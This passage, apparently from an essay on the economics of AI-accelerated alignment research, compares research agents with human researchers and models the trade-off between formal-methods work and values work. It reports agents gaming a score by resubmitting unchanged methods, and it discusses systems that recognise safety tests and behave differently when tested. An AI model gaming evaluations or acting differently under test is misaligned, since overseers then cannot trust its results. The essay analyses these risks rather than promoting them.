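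On all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

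Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved the score without harming the model's general abilities. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not help. Thirty such runs did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But both sets of runs began with the same published literature, so the agents still relied on a good deal of human thought.

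The agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of the model and $150 an hour for each researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding training runs, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. For a funder worried about Goolsbee's finding, agents are an attractive alternative to bidding for scarce experts, at least while there is enough computing power to keep its price from rising.

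Monitoring caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These results come from machine learning. Somebody had decided what counts as sycophancy and written tests for it before the agents started, so an agent could improve the score without any theory of why it is bad to agree with a user who is wrong. The experiment does not show that the same agents could work out what people would want on reflection, and no comparable test of that seems to exist. AI labour can be assigned to value extrapolation today, but nobody knows what its transfer rate would be.

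### Whether checking is the new limit

Both sets of results come from work in which software can check whether an answer is good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks crisp and contrast them with fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. They worry most about fuzzy tasks in which human judgement errs in a consistent way, because people will then keep approving the same kind of mistake. One of their examples is deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a more powerful system. Judging an account of human values seems at least as hard.

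If AI speeds up only the well-defined part of a job, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Suppose a verification project takes 80 hours of proof and 20 hours of judging whether the specification is right. If AI makes the proof ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, and judging rises from 20 to 71 per cent of the total. Even if the proof took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast as before.

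AI research may also be harder to judge than human research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't, and that many copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. To see how much the second problem can matter, suppose five experiments all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five mislead is one in 100,000. But if there is a one-in-twenty chance that the system can recognise all five as tests and behave accordingly, the chance that all five mislead is at least one in twenty, however many more experiments of the same kind the agents run.

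There is a decent case that AI labour could also speed up work that depends on human judgement. A philosopher can take weeks to find a flaw in a definition of harm, but she may recognise one in seconds when shown it. An AI system could make her much more productive by proposing a thousand awkward cases and leaving her to pick out the ones that matter. People also need to judge a specification only once, however many programs are later verified against it. And if people are consistently wrong about some question, an AI system that is wrong about it less often would be an improvement, although that might be hard to confirm.

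Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train AI systems for these tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues regard the first as unsolved because nobody can directly confirm that the skill has carried over, and the second because the easier judgements still have to be combined.

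The point about awkward cases seems to me the most convincing of these objections, but recognising a bad case can only show that a definition is wrong. The developers of a powerful AI system would need to know that the definition is right, and finding no bad cases among a thousand doesn't show that.

### Which expert's hour becomes more valuable

Suppose AI multiplies a proof expert's output by 10 and a philosopher's by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but they fit the idea that proofs are easier to check. One might think that people should then move into formal methods, where each of them now achieves so much, or that they should move into philosophy, because that is what will be scarce. The production function introduced earlier shows when each of these is right. With a multiplier for each field it becomes:

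Y = ((10 × F)^r + (1.5 × V)^r)^(1/r)

F and V now stand for what the two fields would produce without AI. If the number of people in each field stays the same, the worth of a philosopher's hour relative to a proof expert's changes by a factor of (1.5/10)^r, where r = 1 − 1/s and s is the elasticity of substitution. The philosopher's output relative to the proof expert's falls to 0.15 times what it was, but each unit of her work is worth more relative to a unit of proof because proofs have become so plentiful. The factor includes both effects. In the table, 1 means no change.

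| s | Philosopher's output per hour, relative to a proof expert's | Value of a unit of values work, relative to a unit of formal work | Worth of a philosopher's hour, relative to a proof expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 44 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 2.6 | 0.39 |

(When s is 1, r is 0 and the formula itself breaks down, but the factor approaches 1 as r approaches 0.)

If the two fields' outputs complement each other, this progress in AI makes an hour of the philosopher's work nearly seven times as valuable relative to an hour of the proof expert's. If the outputs can replace each other fairly well, that relative value falls to about two-fifths of what it was. The same progress can therefore support opposite advice, depending on s.

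The difference is large enough to change decisions. For the funder with 100 researcher-years to divide among newcomers, the best share for value alignment rises from 37 to 60 per cent once AI arrives if s is 0.5, but falls from 75 to 31 per cent if s is 2.

The effect on our proof engineer is even larger. If an hour of values work was worth three hours of her current work before, it is now worth 20 hours if s is 0.5. She should then move even if she has four years left in her career, needs two years of retraining and has a transfer rate of only 0.30. If s is 2, an hour of values work is now worth less than 1.2 hours of her current work, and with a transfer rate of 0.5 she should stay however long her career is.

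All this assumes that AI multiplies what a proof engineer can do. It may instead produce the proofs without her. If formal output again rises tenfold but an hour of her work adds no more proof than before, every figure in the last column of the table becomes ten times as large, at 67, 10 and 3.9. The philosopher's hour gains value even when the outputs are good substitutes, because the engineer now competes with AI that produces the same proofs.

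OpenAI's account of its October results, in which one prompt usually produced one paper, sounds more like this second case, if it is accurate. But besides proving things, our engineer writes specifications, looks for the cases they miss, and finds out when two rules can't both hold. If AI takes over the proofs, she could spend all her time on this other work, which is what the philosopher most needs from her.
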